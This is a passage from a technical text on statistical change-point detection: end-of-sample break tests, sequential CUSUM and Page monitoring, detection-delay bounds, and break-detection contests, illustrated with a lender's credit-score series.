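The lender could not achieve the backward test's 56.4% power by running it every evening, because this test, too, is valid only for a finished sample. Otto and Breitung's "stacked" version, which they adapted for monitoring, searches over end points as well as starting points. It had 25.2% power when applied once to the same finished samples.

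A longer history can even make the break harder to detect. Horváth, Miller and Rice (2019), in *A new class of change point test statistics of Rényi type*, examine a version of the CUSUM test that adds up deviations from the mean of the whole sample and divides the sum by $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Its 5% critical value is 1.36. The lender's 20 shifted days raise this statistic by about 1.02 in a sample of 200 days (about seven months), but by only 0.50 in a sample of 1,000 days (about three years). In the paper's simulations with very few observations on one side of the break, the power of this test also stayed flat or fell as the sample grew.

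Their remedy is to compare the average before each candidate date with the average after it, without shrinking the difference near the ends. They leave out only about $\log T$ observations at each end, which is five in a sample of 200. This "Rényi" statistic had the highest power in their simulations of breaks very near an end. In *On detecting end-of-sample instabilities*, Busetti (2012) proposes restricting the search to the last part of the sample, or giving later dates more weight. These methods are all somewhat less sensitive to earlier breaks. That is usually a good trade for a deployed model, since the operator has presumably tested the older data already.

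### Dating a late break

Even if a test detects the change, the operator may get its date badly wrong. Otto and Breitung compared the usual least-squares estimate of the date with their own estimate, which takes the point where the backward sum is largest relative to its noise. They used samples of 200 observations with the same step of 0.8. The table converts their results into numbers of observations. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

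| Position of the break | Least squares: average error | Least squares: typical error | Backward CUSUM: average error | Backward CUSUM: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the sample | 2 late | 10 | 4 early | 16 |
| 90% | 8 early | 34 | 6 early | 24 |
| 95% | 28 early | 64 | 10 early | 34 |
| 99% | 80 early | 112 | 30 early | 60 |

With so few shifted observations, chance fluctuations elsewhere in the sample often look more like a break than the real one does. Almost all of the sample comes before the real break, so the estimated break date tends to be too early. The backward method is better for breaks in roughly the last 15% of the sample and worse for breaks in the middle.

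On day 220, 20 days after the rise, the lender's least-squares estimate of the break date is typically off by 34 days. Bai's formula gave only 17 days either side because it assumes plenty of data on both sides of the break. If the lender searched the release log around the estimated date, it could easily blame a harmless update from the month before the rise. It could also discard a month of sound data when choosing what to retrain on.

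### Andrews's end-of-sample test

When only one or two observations follow the break, the usual critical values can also fail. One reason is that non-normal errors no longer average out. Another is that a test may estimate the noise from very few errors. One of the predictive tests in McCracken's simulations used only the forecast errors after the split to estimate the noise. When the split came two observations before the end of a 200-observation sample, this test gave false alarms in 30% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

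Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, designed a test for a post-shift sample that may contain as little as one observation. The analyst names the date of the suspected change, as in a Chow test, but takes the critical value from the stable part of the series itself. For a series with a constant mean, one form of the statistic is

$$S = \Big(\sum_{t=n_1+1}^{n_1+m} (y_t - \bar y)\Big)^2$$

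where $\bar y$ is the mean of the whole sample. The analyst then slides a window of $m$ observations along the stable period and computes the same quantity for each of the $n_1 - m + 1$ blocks. If $S$ is larger than 95% of these values, the test rejects at the 5% level.

Suppose the lender had replaced a data supplier the night before day 201, which gave it a date to test. The daily averages for days 201 to 203 are 12.9, 12.1 and 12.8%. The mean of all 203 days is 12.01%, the three deviations from it add up to 1.77, and $S$ is 3.13. The 200 stable days contain 198 blocks of three consecutive days. If eight of these blocks have a value above 3.13, the p-value is 8/198, or 4%, and the lender rejects the hypothesis of no change.

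A mean fitted to the stable days lies slightly closer to those days than to new ones, so comparing the blocks with that mean would make the critical value too low. When $m$ is 1, Andrews therefore compares each stable day with the mean of the other stable days. He makes a similar adjustment for longer blocks.

*Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Multiple Treated Units* (2019) uses another version of the statistic, which squares each error before adding them up. This version can detect errors that have grown in both directions, which would cancel out in a plain sum, but it is less sensitive to a steady shift. Over the lender's 20 days, with normal noise, its power would be about 50%, compared with over 90% for the version that adds the errors before squaring.

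The test works for tiny post-shift samples because, if nothing has changed, the last block is just another block from the same process. As the stable period grows, the distribution of its block values approaches the true distribution of $S$, and the false-alarm rate approaches 5%. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves this for a single suspect observation. The noise doesn't have to be normal, and neighbouring days may depend on each other. But the process must be stationary, meaning its distribution stays the same throughout the stable period, which rules out a changing variance. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) extends the method to series that wander individually but keep a stable relation to one another.

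The number of blocks can make the test look more precise than it is, because neighbouring blocks share most of their observations. With 180 stable days and a window of 20, there are 161 blocks but only nine that don't overlap, which is very few for estimating a 95th percentile. The test therefore suits the lender better in the first few days after the break than on the twentieth.

A longer history makes the critical value more accurate, but it cannot reduce the noise in the suspect observations. For the lender's step, with normal noise and an unlimited history, the power is 13% with one suspect day and 28% with three. A test is consistent if its power approaches one as the sample grows. McCracken notes that Andrews's test is not consistent, because the number of observations after the break stays fixed, but that it can still have reasonable power in simulations.

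Iacone and colleagues measured that power in a simulated comparison of two forecasters, with samples of 80 observations and 10,000 repetitions. They multiplied the variance of one forecaster's measurement error in the last observation only. The false-alarm rate was 4.6%, and the power was 17% when they doubled the variance, 43% when they quadrupled it and 67% when they multiplied it by eight. The rejection rate of a standard test comparing the forecasters' average accuracy over the whole sample never exceeded 5.3% in these cases, so that test was useless for detecting a change this brief.

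They also found that a one-observation window works poorly for lasting changes. When the variance quadrupled for the last 20 observations, Andrews's test on the final observation alone had a power of 15%, while a test that averaged over 30% of the sample reached 88%. An operator using Andrews's test should therefore lengthen the window as days accumulate and allow for the extra false alarms from repeated testing.

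With a window of several observations, the analyst can weight the errors to allow for dependence between days. Andrews recommended estimating that dependence from the whole sample, including the suspect observations. In simulations with three disturbed observations, Iacone and colleagues found that a large disturbance inflates the resulting estimate of the noise, which weakens the test. As they increased the disturbance, the power of Andrews's version fell from 78% to 72% before recovering to 85%. When they estimated the dependence only from the stable period, power rose from 94% to 100% over the same range, with a slightly higher false-alarm rate (5.9% against 5.3%).

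Andrews's test has also missed a change in real data that other tests detected. Horváth and colleagues applied several tests to daily returns of American bank shares, using samples that began in January 2005 and ended on successive days from August to October 2008. The Rényi test detected a change with about half a month of data after the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on 15 September, and ordinary CUSUM tests needed about half a month more. Andrews's test detected nothing by the end of October, even though Horváth and colleagues had given it the date of the bankruptcy. They suspect that its statistic gives too little weight to the end of the sample. The data may also have violated the test's assumptions, since the variance of the errors changed over time.

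For a brief disturbance at an unknown date, Iacone and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which raises an alarm if any squared value in a new stretch of data exceeds the largest one in the stable period. With 76 stable observations and four new ones, this happens 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The check was only a little less powerful than Andrews's test, at 34% against 43% when the variance of the last observation quadrupled. But it responds only to extremes, and the lender's step is small enough that the new values stay within the range of the old data for weeks.

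### When the test finds nothing

These tests will often miss a shift in the days after it happens, and the lower a test's power, the less a negative result should reassure an operator. Suppose the lender knows that the economy is worsening and thinks there is a 10% chance that the average score rose by 0.8 standard deviations about 20 days ago. If a forward CUSUM test finds no break, that chance remains about 10%, because the test would probably have found none either way. A negative sup-Wald test lowers it to 6%, and a negative backward CUSUM test lowers it to 5%. Only a test at a known date would lower it to about 1%, and if the suspected shift were five days old instead of 20, even that test would leave the chance at 6%.

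An operator can make a negative result more informative by recording the smallest shift that the test would have detected with 80% power. With 200 reference days and a known break date, that shift is 2.8 standard deviations one day after the break, 1.3 after five days and 0.66 after 20. For the lender, a negative test on day 205 is fair evidence against a rise from 12.0% to 12.6% or more, but little evidence against the actual rise, which was to 12.4%.

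## Theory and simulation: monitoring as data arrive and the detection delay

The lender receives one new figure every evening, but rerunning one of these tests each time would not work. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that a test designed to be run once will eventually signal a break that isn't there if it is repeated at every new observation.

Suppose the lender knows that the old mean is exactly 12.0% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Each evening it adds up the deviations from 12.0 since monitoring began and divides the total by $0.5\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of days. If nothing has changed, the result is a standard normal variable, with a 5% chance of falling outside ±1.96 on any given evening. But the lender checks every evening, so the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 32% after 50 evenings and 53% after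 1,000. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the extremes of this scaled total grow like $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$. That is 1.97 at a thousand days and only 2.29 at a million, but it has no upper limit, so the scaled total will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

### The CUSUM monitoring procedure

Chu and colleagues let the threshold rise with time. Their CUSUM procedure begins with a reference period of $T$ observations, which they assume to contain no break. For each later observation, the operator computes the same one-step forecast error as in the forward CUSUM test, but starts adding the errors up only when monitoring begins. For a series with a constant mean, the error and the running sum are

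$$w_t = \frac{y_t - \bar y_{t-1}}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(t-1)}}, \qquad Q_t = \sum_{i=T+1}^{t} w_i$$

where $\bar y_{t-1}$ is the average of all earlier observations. In a regression, the forecast comes from the coefficients estimated on all earlier data. The procedure sounds an alarm the first time that

$$|Q_t| > \sigma \sqrt{t\,\Big(\ln\frac{t}{T} + 2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)}$$

If nothing changes and the reference period is long, the probability that the sum ever crosses this boundary, however long monitoring lasts, is $\alpha$.

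The lender's averages on days 201 to 203 are 12.9, 12.1 and 12.8%, after 200 reference days with a mean of 12.0%. The first forecast is 12.0%, and the error, after the slight rescaling, is 0.90 points. The second forecast is 12.004%, because the average now includes day 201, and the error is 0.10 points. The third error is 0.79 points. The errors sum to 1.79 points, or 3.6 standard deviations, which is below the day 203 boundary of 34.9 standard deviations for $\alpha = 5\%$.

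Just after the rise, each error averages 0.8σ, but the errors shrink as the forecasts gradually adjust to the new level. After $k$ days at the new level, the sum of the errors averages about $160\,\sigma \ln(1 + k/200)$, which is 15σ after 20 days and 40σ after 57. By then the boundary has also risen to 40σ, so the typical alarm comes about eight weeks after the rise.

A later variant, used in *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (Fremdt, 2013), avoids the shrinking errors by forecasting from the reference period alone. However, any error in the reference mean then enters every forecast. With 200 reference days, the mean is typically off by 0.07σ, which adds up to 71σ over 1,000 days of monitoring even if nothing has changed. The boundary has to be wide enough to allow for this drift.

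### Why later breaks take longer to detect

Monitoring can have a fixed horizon, such as the next 200 days, or an unlimited one. Gösmann, Kley and Dette (2020), in *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring*, say the main disadvantage of a fixed horizon is that it must be chosen before monitoring starts. An operator who reaches the end without an alarm must begin another run, which brings another chance of a false alarm. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five successive runs have a 23% chance of producing at least one.

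The running sum reacts more slowly the later the break comes, for the same reasons that the forward CUSUM test misses late breaks: the errors from before the break add only noise, and the boundary keeps widening. After 1,000 stable days that noise has a standard deviation of 32σ, and the sum may be on the wrong side of zero when the break arrives. Otto and Breitung's unlimited version of the forward CUSUM uses a straight boundary, which for 200 reference observations and $\alpha = 5\%$ is

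$$13.5\,\sigma\,\Big(1 + \frac{t-T}{100}\Big)$$

The boundary is 27σ after 100 days of monitoring and about 149σ after 1,000. Even if it stopped rising at day 1,000, a shift that adds at most 0.8σ a day would need more than six months to add up to 149σ.

The boundary of Chu and colleagues starts much higher, at 35σ, but it rises roughly with the square root of time and reaches only 97σ after 1,000 days. It therefore detects early breaks more slowly and late ones faster. The operator must choose between the two boundaries without knowing when the break will come.

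### Moving windows, Page's procedure and backward sums

The simplest remedy is to add up only the most recent errors, say the last 20. Twenty days after the lender's rise, the window contains only shifted days, and their errors sum to about 16σ on average, with noise of 4.5σ. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would add only 4σ and would usually go unnoticed, while a window of three or four days would detect a very large shift sooner. Fremdt regards this strong dependence on window length as the drawback of moving sums. Kirch and Stoehr (2019), in *Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics*, found that a modified moving sum did almost as well as the full running sum for early changes and better for later ones. Their framework also includes a rank-based version, which is less sensitive to outliers.

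The British statistician E. S. Page had published another remedy in 1954, for quality control in factories. His rule subtracts a small allowance each day and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. To detect a rise of $\delta$ standard deviations, the allowance is $\delta/2$:

$$P_t = \max\Big(0,\; P_{t-1} + z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\Big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the day's deviation from the old mean, in standard deviations. The lender's three days have deviations of 1.8, 0.2 and 1.6, so with $\delta = 0.8$ the total goes from 0 to 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4. Until the mean rises, the total drifts down by 0.4 a day and stays near zero, so little noise accumulates even over 1,000 days. After the mean rises, the total climbs by 0.4 a day on average.

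The lender's crude rule took 72 days to detect the rise when its threshold allowed a false alarm about every two years. For Page's rule with an alarm threshold of 5.7, a standard approximation gives the same false-alarm rate and an average delay of 14 days.

But the lender has to choose $\delta$ in advance. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor choice can greatly reduce power. If the lender had chosen $\delta$ for a rise of two standard deviations and kept the same two years between false alarms, detecting the actual rise would take about 23 days instead of 14. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed a version that covers all shifts above a chosen minimum.

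Fremdt adapted Page's idea to regressions and combined it with a widening boundary. The statistic is the distance between the current running sum and its lowest earlier value, or its highest earlier value when the monitor is looking for a fall. In his simulations, the Page version and the ordinary running sum detected breaks at the start of monitoring about equally fast. The Page version detected later breaks faster, and the later the break, the larger its advantage.

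Fremdt also applied both procedures to daily returns of two US share portfolios, with 600 trading days up to October 2006 as the reference period. A retrospective estimate put the break in the first portfolio at 24 July 2007, at the start of the financial crisis. Page's version signalled on 30 October and the ordinary one on 3 December. Summing squared errors brought the alarms forward to 6 and 7 August, so squaring the errors mattered more here than the choice of procedure. In the second portfolio, neither procedure had signalled from the plain errors by March 2009. With squared errors, Page's version signalled on 2 January 2008 and the ordinary one on 1 February, and Fremdt suspects that the change was mainly in the variance.

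Page's version still compares recent data with the original reference period, whereas Gösmann and colleagues let the reference period grow. Suppose the original reference period is days 1–200. On day 260, an ordinary running sum compares days 1–200 with days 201–260. Page's version compares days 1–200 with the latest day, the latest two days and so on. Gösmann and colleagues' method splits all the data at each possible date since day 200 and compares everything before the split with everything after it. In their simulations, this was more powerful than the other two methods. Holmes and Kojadinovic (2020), in *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic*, make the same comparisons but give more weight to those with a long stretch before the split. Their simulations suggest this is better still, unless the change comes at the very beginning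 of monitoring.

To use Otto and Breitung's stacked backward CUSUM, the operator computes a new set of backward sums every evening, going back only as far as the start of monitoring. With a fixed horizon, the boundary for each sum depends only on the number of errors in it. For 200 reference observations and 200 days of monitoring, the boundary for a sum of $k$ errors is $17\sigma(1 + k/100)$, so a short sum has the same boundary on day 210 as on day 390. A longer horizon raises the boundary, with a leading factor of 12σ for 40 days of monitoring and 21σ for 1,800.

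Otto and Breitung also simulated monitoring that began after 200 reference observations, again with a rise of 0.8 standard deviations. When monitoring was limited to 200 observations, the average delay of the forward sum rose from 27 to 45 observations as the break moved from 20 to 100 observations into the monitoring period. The average delay of the stacked version was 26 or 27 observations wherever the break came. The next table gives their results for unlimited monitoring, with false alarms counted over 3,800 observations.

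| Procedure | False alarms | Delay, break after 100 observations | After 200 | After 600 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 2.2% | 70 | 80 | 112 | 137 |
| Forward CUSUM, straight boundary | 4.8% | 46 | 70 | 162 | 255 |
| Page's procedure, Fremdt's version | 4.3% | 54 | 77 | 170 | 264 |
| Stacked backward CUSUM | 3.8% | 28 | 34 | 57 | 81 |

The stacked version was the fastest in every case. Its delay still grows, because with an unlimited horizon its boundary must also rise with the square root of the full length of the series. The procedure of Chu and colleagues was slowest for early breaks, partly because its false-alarm rate was less than half the permitted 5%, but for late breaks it was faster than both procedures with steeper boundaries.

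Page's procedure did slightly worse here than the forward sum, although Fremdt had found it better for late breaks. The boundaries account for much of this difference. Fremdt gave both procedures the same type of boundary. In Otto and Breitung's comparison, the boundary for Page's procedure had widened to about 197σ after 1,000 observations, compared with 149σ for the forward sum, so resetting the sum helped little.

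A plain sum of forecast errors can also miss a change in a regression coefficient, because the sum stays near zero if the resulting errors cancel out on average. In a simulated example, the procedures of Chu and colleagues and of Fremdt had no power to detect such a change. Otto and Breitung avoid the problem by also multiplying each error by the explanatory variables and monitoring those products. The lender could face such a break if the link between debt and default grew stronger, raising the risk of heavily indebted applicants and lowering that of the others.

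They also tried their procedure on daily counts of new coronavirus infections in the United States in 2020. For reference periods, they used six weeks of data after the first peak and six weeks after the second. To remove the weekly pattern, they replaced each day's count with its change from seven days earlier. Both the stacked and the forward version signalled a rise at the end of June and again at the end of September, with the stacked version signalling between 2 and 16 days sooner. This agrees with the simulations, although the infection data are much less tidy. However, two waves are a small sample, and the researchers could use hindsight to place the reference periods in the lulls between them.

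### Two ways of limiting false alarms

Econometric monitoring procedures limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. Industrial quality control instead sets the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to Lorden's work, traces this measure to Page's 1954 paper. A rule with a constant threshold and a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. In *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure*, Fremdt (2013) recounts that Chu and colleagues wanted a different approach because, in economics, continuing to observe a stable process costs nothing, so there is no reason to accept an eventual false alarm.

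False alarms from a rule like Page's arrive almost at random, so it is easy to convert between the average run length and the chance of a false alarm within a given period. With an average run length of two years, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is about 39%. To keep that chance to 5% over 200 days, the lender would need an average run length of about 3,900 days, or nearly eleven years.

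Confusing the two can make a rule far too strict or too lax. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives an example from language models. Its monitor checks a model's answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and is designed to raise an alarm as soon as the model begins to make things up. An answer has about 120 tokens, and each could trigger a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate of about one in 10,000 per token.

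For most AI monitoring, the average run length seems the more useful measure. Operators usually investigate an alarm and then resume monitoring, so they need to know how often to expect false alarms. If they monitor 50 unrelated series, each with an average run length of 1,000 days, they should expect a false alarm every 20 days. Controlling the total probability of a false alarm makes more sense when an alarm triggers a drastic step such as withdrawing the model. Many betting-based monitors from machine-learning research also control this probability.

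The average run length is easy to get wrong when the reference period is short. The lender's figure of two years was calculated as if the old mean were known exactly. If the lender's estimate of that mean from 200 days is off by one standard error, the actual average run length could be about 400 days or about 1,400, depending on the direction of the error.

In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) adapt Page's procedure to control the total probability of a false alarm. They prove that a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time is enough if the operator knows the distributions before and after the change. They also propose a version for unknown means, with thresholds that are valid in samples of any size. For the lender's step, with a 5% false-alarm probability and a horizon of 4,000 days, their delay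 guarantee requires about 1,660 reference days and ensures an alarm only within about as many days after the break. The actual delay would normally be much shorter, but the lender couldn't rely on the guarantee.

### The shortest possible delay

A better procedure could cut the delay only so far. Lorden proved in 1971 that for long average run lengths, the worst-case average delay of any procedure is at least about

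$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx$$

where $\gamma$ is the average run length, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of an observation before and after the change. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each observation, the operator can calculate how many times more probable it is under the new distribution than under the old one. The logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence for a change, and $D$ is the average amount of evidence that one observation supplies after the change. The bound divides the evidence needed to keep false alarms rare by the evidence that arrives each day. "Worst case" here means the least favourable break date and the least favourable data before the break.

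For a rise of $\delta$ standard deviations in a normal series, $D$ is $\delta^2/2$, or 0.32 for the lender. With an average run length of 1,000 days, the formula gives 6.91/0.32, or about 22 days.

The formula leaves out a constant that matters unless the delay is very long. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that a slightly modified form of Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for independent observations from known distributions. The delay of Page's rule is therefore a better guide than the formula to what the lender can achieve. By the same approximation as before, that delay is about 15 days for an average run length of 1,000 days and about 19 days for an average run length of 3,900 days, which is equivalent to a 5% chance of a false alarm in 200 days.

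That leaves little room to improve on the stacked backward CUSUM, which took 26 days under a similar limit on false alarms. Even the best possible procedure would alert the lender only about a week sooner. Unlike Page's rule, the stacked version can be used without knowing the size or direction of the shift, and it estimates the old mean from the data.

Under the formula, doubling the average run length halves the rate of false alarms and adds only about two days to the lender's delay. The size of the shift matters much more, since a rise half as large supplies a quarter of the evidence per day and takes about four times as long to detect. If the day-to-day noise comes mainly from the limited number of applicants, a lender with four times as many applicants would cut the delay to about a quarter. Splitting the daily average into hourly ones wouldn't have this effect, because the same applicants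 supply the same total evidence.

Controlling the total probability of a false alarm lengthens the delay. With one choice of constants in Huang and Veeravalli's rising threshold and a total probability of 5%, the lender's delay would be about 45 days for a break after 200 days of monitoring and 54 days for a break after 1,000. The threshold has to keep rising, but a logarithmic rise adds far less delay than the straight boundary, which made the delay more than three and a half times as long over the same range.

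Uncertainty about the old distribution lengthens the minimum delay too. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the bound to cases where the operator knows only a class of possible distributions before the change. The bound then uses the divergence of the new distribution from the closest member of that class. If the lender knew only that the old mean was between 11.9 and 12.1%, a new mean of 12.4% might be a rise of only 0.6 standard deviations. The formula would then give 38 days instead of 22.

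Itkin calculated the bound for his hallucination monitor, which computes 33 numbers for each token. He estimated a divergence of 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at an average run length of 100 tokens. His best detectors caught the onset of fewer than a third of the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. With the missed ones included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. The minimum itself may also be too low, because he estimated the divergence by treating the 33 numbers as independent normal variables. A Page-type detector built on the same assumption needed 41 tokens, which suggests that the assumption fits the data poorly and that the calculated minimum is a weak guide to what a real monitor can achieve.

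### Changes in the whole distribution

The lender's calculations so far all concern a shift in the mean. Suppose instead that half the applicants become safer and half riskier, so the average score stays at 12.0%. A running sum of the daily averages would miss this change. *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2026) proposes a procedure that tests for any change in the distribution of the observations and allows neighbouring observations to depend on each other. It needs only a measure of distance between two observations, which may be numbers, curves or networks.

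The procedure compares an earlier stretch of data with a recent one. It doubles the average distance between an observation from the earlier stretch and one from the recent stretch, then subtracts the average distance within each stretch. The result is close to zero if both stretches come from the same distribution. The operator repeats this for many possible change dates, using all the data up to each date as the earlier stretch, much as Gösmann and colleagues do for means. To set the threshold, Boniece and colleagues estimate from the reference period how strongly the observations depend on one another, then simulate how the statistic behaves when nothing has changed.

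The procedure gave false alarms in 1.8% to 7.1% of simulated series, against a target of 5%. The simulations covered several kinds of dependence, 100 to 500 reference observations, and monitoring periods up to five times as long as the reference period. This is good control of false alarms for a method that has to estimate the dependence from so little data.

Boniece and colleagues also compared delays, with 300 reference observations and a break 300 observations into monitoring. When only the volatility or the dependence between observations changed, their method was much faster than recent methods designed to detect changes in the mean. Surprisingly, it was also usually the fastest when only the mean shifted, although one of the mean-based methods did better when the shift came very late. They set each method's threshold by simulating the true no-change process, which an operator doesn't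 know.

They then applied the method to real data, including US domestic flights from 1 March 2020, with all of 2019 as the reference period. They first removed the calendar pattern and the dependence between days, using a model fitted only to 2019, and monitored what was left. An operator could treat logs with a weekly cycle in the same way. The cancellation rates triggered an alarm on 18 March, a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The shares of flights on each route followed on 24 March, and a measure of the large-scale structure of the network on 26 March. The order was reversed in the early summer of 2025, when the network measure triggered an alarm on 7 June, the route shares on 18 June and the cancellation rates on 2 July. Monitoring only one of these series would have delayed detection in at least one of the two years.

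The other examples are less clear. Around Hurricane Nicholas in 2021, the method signalled a change in Texan electricity prices and demand forecasts one day before landfall, while a mean-based method detected no change. Before Winter Storm Uri the same year, the mean-based method signalled a day earlier. The method also signalled a change in the returns of the dollar against the yen in early June 2026, eleven months after monitoring began. Two mean-based methods had detected no change by then. Boniece and colleagues note that the Japanese authorities had intervened in the currency market in May. Nobody knows whether or when the distribution of returns changed, so the signal could also be a false alarm.

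The method compares every observation with every other, so computing time grows with the square of the length of the series. This hardly matters for daily figures, but it would for a log of every request. High-dimensional data, such as lists of numbers that represent a text's content, also make the threshold harder to set. In simulations with 50 or 500 dimensions and 500 reference observations, Boniece and colleagues switched to smoother measures of similarity, which are easier to calibrate. With these measures, false alarms occurred in 1.5% to 5.2% of series. Boniece and colleagues warn that the same amount of reference data may not be enough for every measure of similarity and every kind of dependence.

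## Experiments with shifts planted at known dates

The simulations so far used series generated from simple formulas, usually with a shift in only the mean or variance. Experimenters can make the task harder by planting a change in more varied data, such as thousands of dissimilar series, photographs or clinical notes. Because they know the date of the change, they can count misses and false alarms and measure how long detection took.

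### The ADIA Lab contests

ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ran two contests of this kind with CrunchDAO, a platform for data-science competitions. In 2025, contestants received complete series of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 observations, each with one marked date. They gave each series a single score between 0 and 1 for their confidence that the process had changed at that date, under the rules in CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge*. The task was therefore a retrospective test at a known date, like Chow's. Contestants could train their methods on about 10,000 synthetic series with known answers. The breaks affected the mean, the variance, the shape or tails of the distribution, or the dependence between observations.

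The organisers ranked entries by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen series with a break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen series without one. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge* lists AUC values from 89.85% for second place to 86.72% for tenth. AUC is calculated without choosing an alarm threshold, so these values don't include a false-alarm rate. If each entry's scores for series with and without breaks followed bell curves of equal width, the second-place entry would detect about 56% of breaks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tenth-place entry about 47%.

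That is modest for such long series and a known date. With 1,000 independent reference observations, a comparison of means needs only 33 later observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation with 80% power. Many of the contest's breaks must have been smaller or of kinds that such a comparison would miss.

The successful entries used classical tests only as parts of larger methods. In *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge Solution*, the second-place contestant, aParsecFromFuture, computed 2,408 numbers from each series, including the results of an F-test, Levene's test for equal variances and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions. A classifier trained on the labelled series then combined the most useful of these numbers. Hong and Gu, two undergraduates, first tried a neural network that compared the two segments as if they were sentences, but its AUC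 was close to that of random guessing. They later reached 88.62% on the public leaderboard with a different approach.

*Performance Summary*, by another contestant, compares 25 detectors on two small sets of series. A selection of its results shows how the classical tests performed on their own.

| Detector | AUC, first set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test, which compares two means | 0.46 | 0.64 |
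| Hypothesis tests only | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Trained classifier with 7 inputs | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Trained classifier with strong penalties on complexity | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Trained classifier that ranked first on the first set | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Transformer, a type of neural network | 0.54 | 0.49 |

In the overview *Structural Break Detection*, the contestant concludes that pure statistical tests are unstable and that complex classifiers overfit, learning accidental features of the first set. Both may be true, but the sets were very small. The published detection rates are consistent with 30 breaks in one set and 33 in the other, and CrunchDAO's file for local testing held only 100 series. With 30 breaks among 100 series, chance typically moves the AUC of a useless detector by about 0.06 in either direction. Much of the t-test's rise from 0.46 to 0.64 could therefore be luck, and the best of 25 detectors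 on a small set will usually do worse on the next one. The best classifier's lead over the t-test is harder to attribute to chance, and the official scores also favour trained classifiers.

These classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled breaks from the same source as the test data, an advantage that operators rarely have. They may also have learned patterns specific to that source. In Inni Dynamics' *Structural Break Detection*, which describes the seventh-place entry, the most important input was the ratio of variance to mean across the entire series, which carried 23% of the total weight. The next input carried less than 2%. Because the ratio is computed over the whole series, it cannot show whether anything changed at the marked date. Its weight suggests that series with breaks also differed in overall spread, perhaps because of how the organisers generated them. The later benchmark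 uses new test series from the same generator, so a classifier that had learned such a pattern would keep its advantage there.

The 2026 contest no longer marked the date of a possible break because, as the organisers note in CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab x Crunch* (2026), real breaks happen in the middle of ongoing data. In the real-time edition of CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge*, each series begins with 1,000 to 5,000 reference observations that contain no break. Another 10 to 1,000 observations then arrive one at a time. Half of the series have one permanent break among these later observations, and the rest have none. After each observation, the contestant's program must submit a score for how likely it is that a break has already happened before it receives the next one.

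The organisers compute a separate AUC at each step $t$, comparing the series that have already broken with those that haven't, and then take a weighted average:

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\, q_t\, A_t}{\sum_t p_t\, q_t}$$

Here $A_t$ is the AUC at step $t$, $p_t$ is the number of series that have broken by then, and $q_t$ is the number that haven't. The measure compares series only at the same step, so raising all its scores over time doesn't help a program, even though breaks become more common.

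This measure gives speed less weight than an operator would. If breaks are equally likely at every step, half of those that occur by step 500 are more than 250 observations old at that point. A detector that always needed 50 observations to detect a break would miss only a tenth of them at that step. The measure also does not measure how many false alarms a program would raise over a whole run at a given threshold. ADIA Lab's contest page, *Structural Break*, lists 26–28 October 2026 as the dates for announcing the winners but gives no scores.

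Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTS-Agent*, used the 2025 contest series to test whether software could find the dates of breaks. They cut out a window around each break and joined the windows into longer series with several breaks. Their system uses a language model to choose among eight detection methods and improve the chosen one by trial and error on labelled data. They counted a break as found if the estimated date was within ten observations of the true one. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and spurious breaks, averaged between 0.44 and 0.67 depending on the language model. On simpler simulated series whose mean and variance changed, it averaged between 0.76 and 0.86. Each average covers only three runs, and for the language model that scored best on the contest data, the standard deviation between runs was 0.29. The system analysed finished series, and a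 monitor would have the harder task of deciding as the data arrive.

### Betting against "no change"

Operators can rarely collect thousands of labelled breaks, but they usually have some records from normal operation. Machine-learning researchers have developed a family of monitors that need only these records and are built as a series of bets that something has changed.

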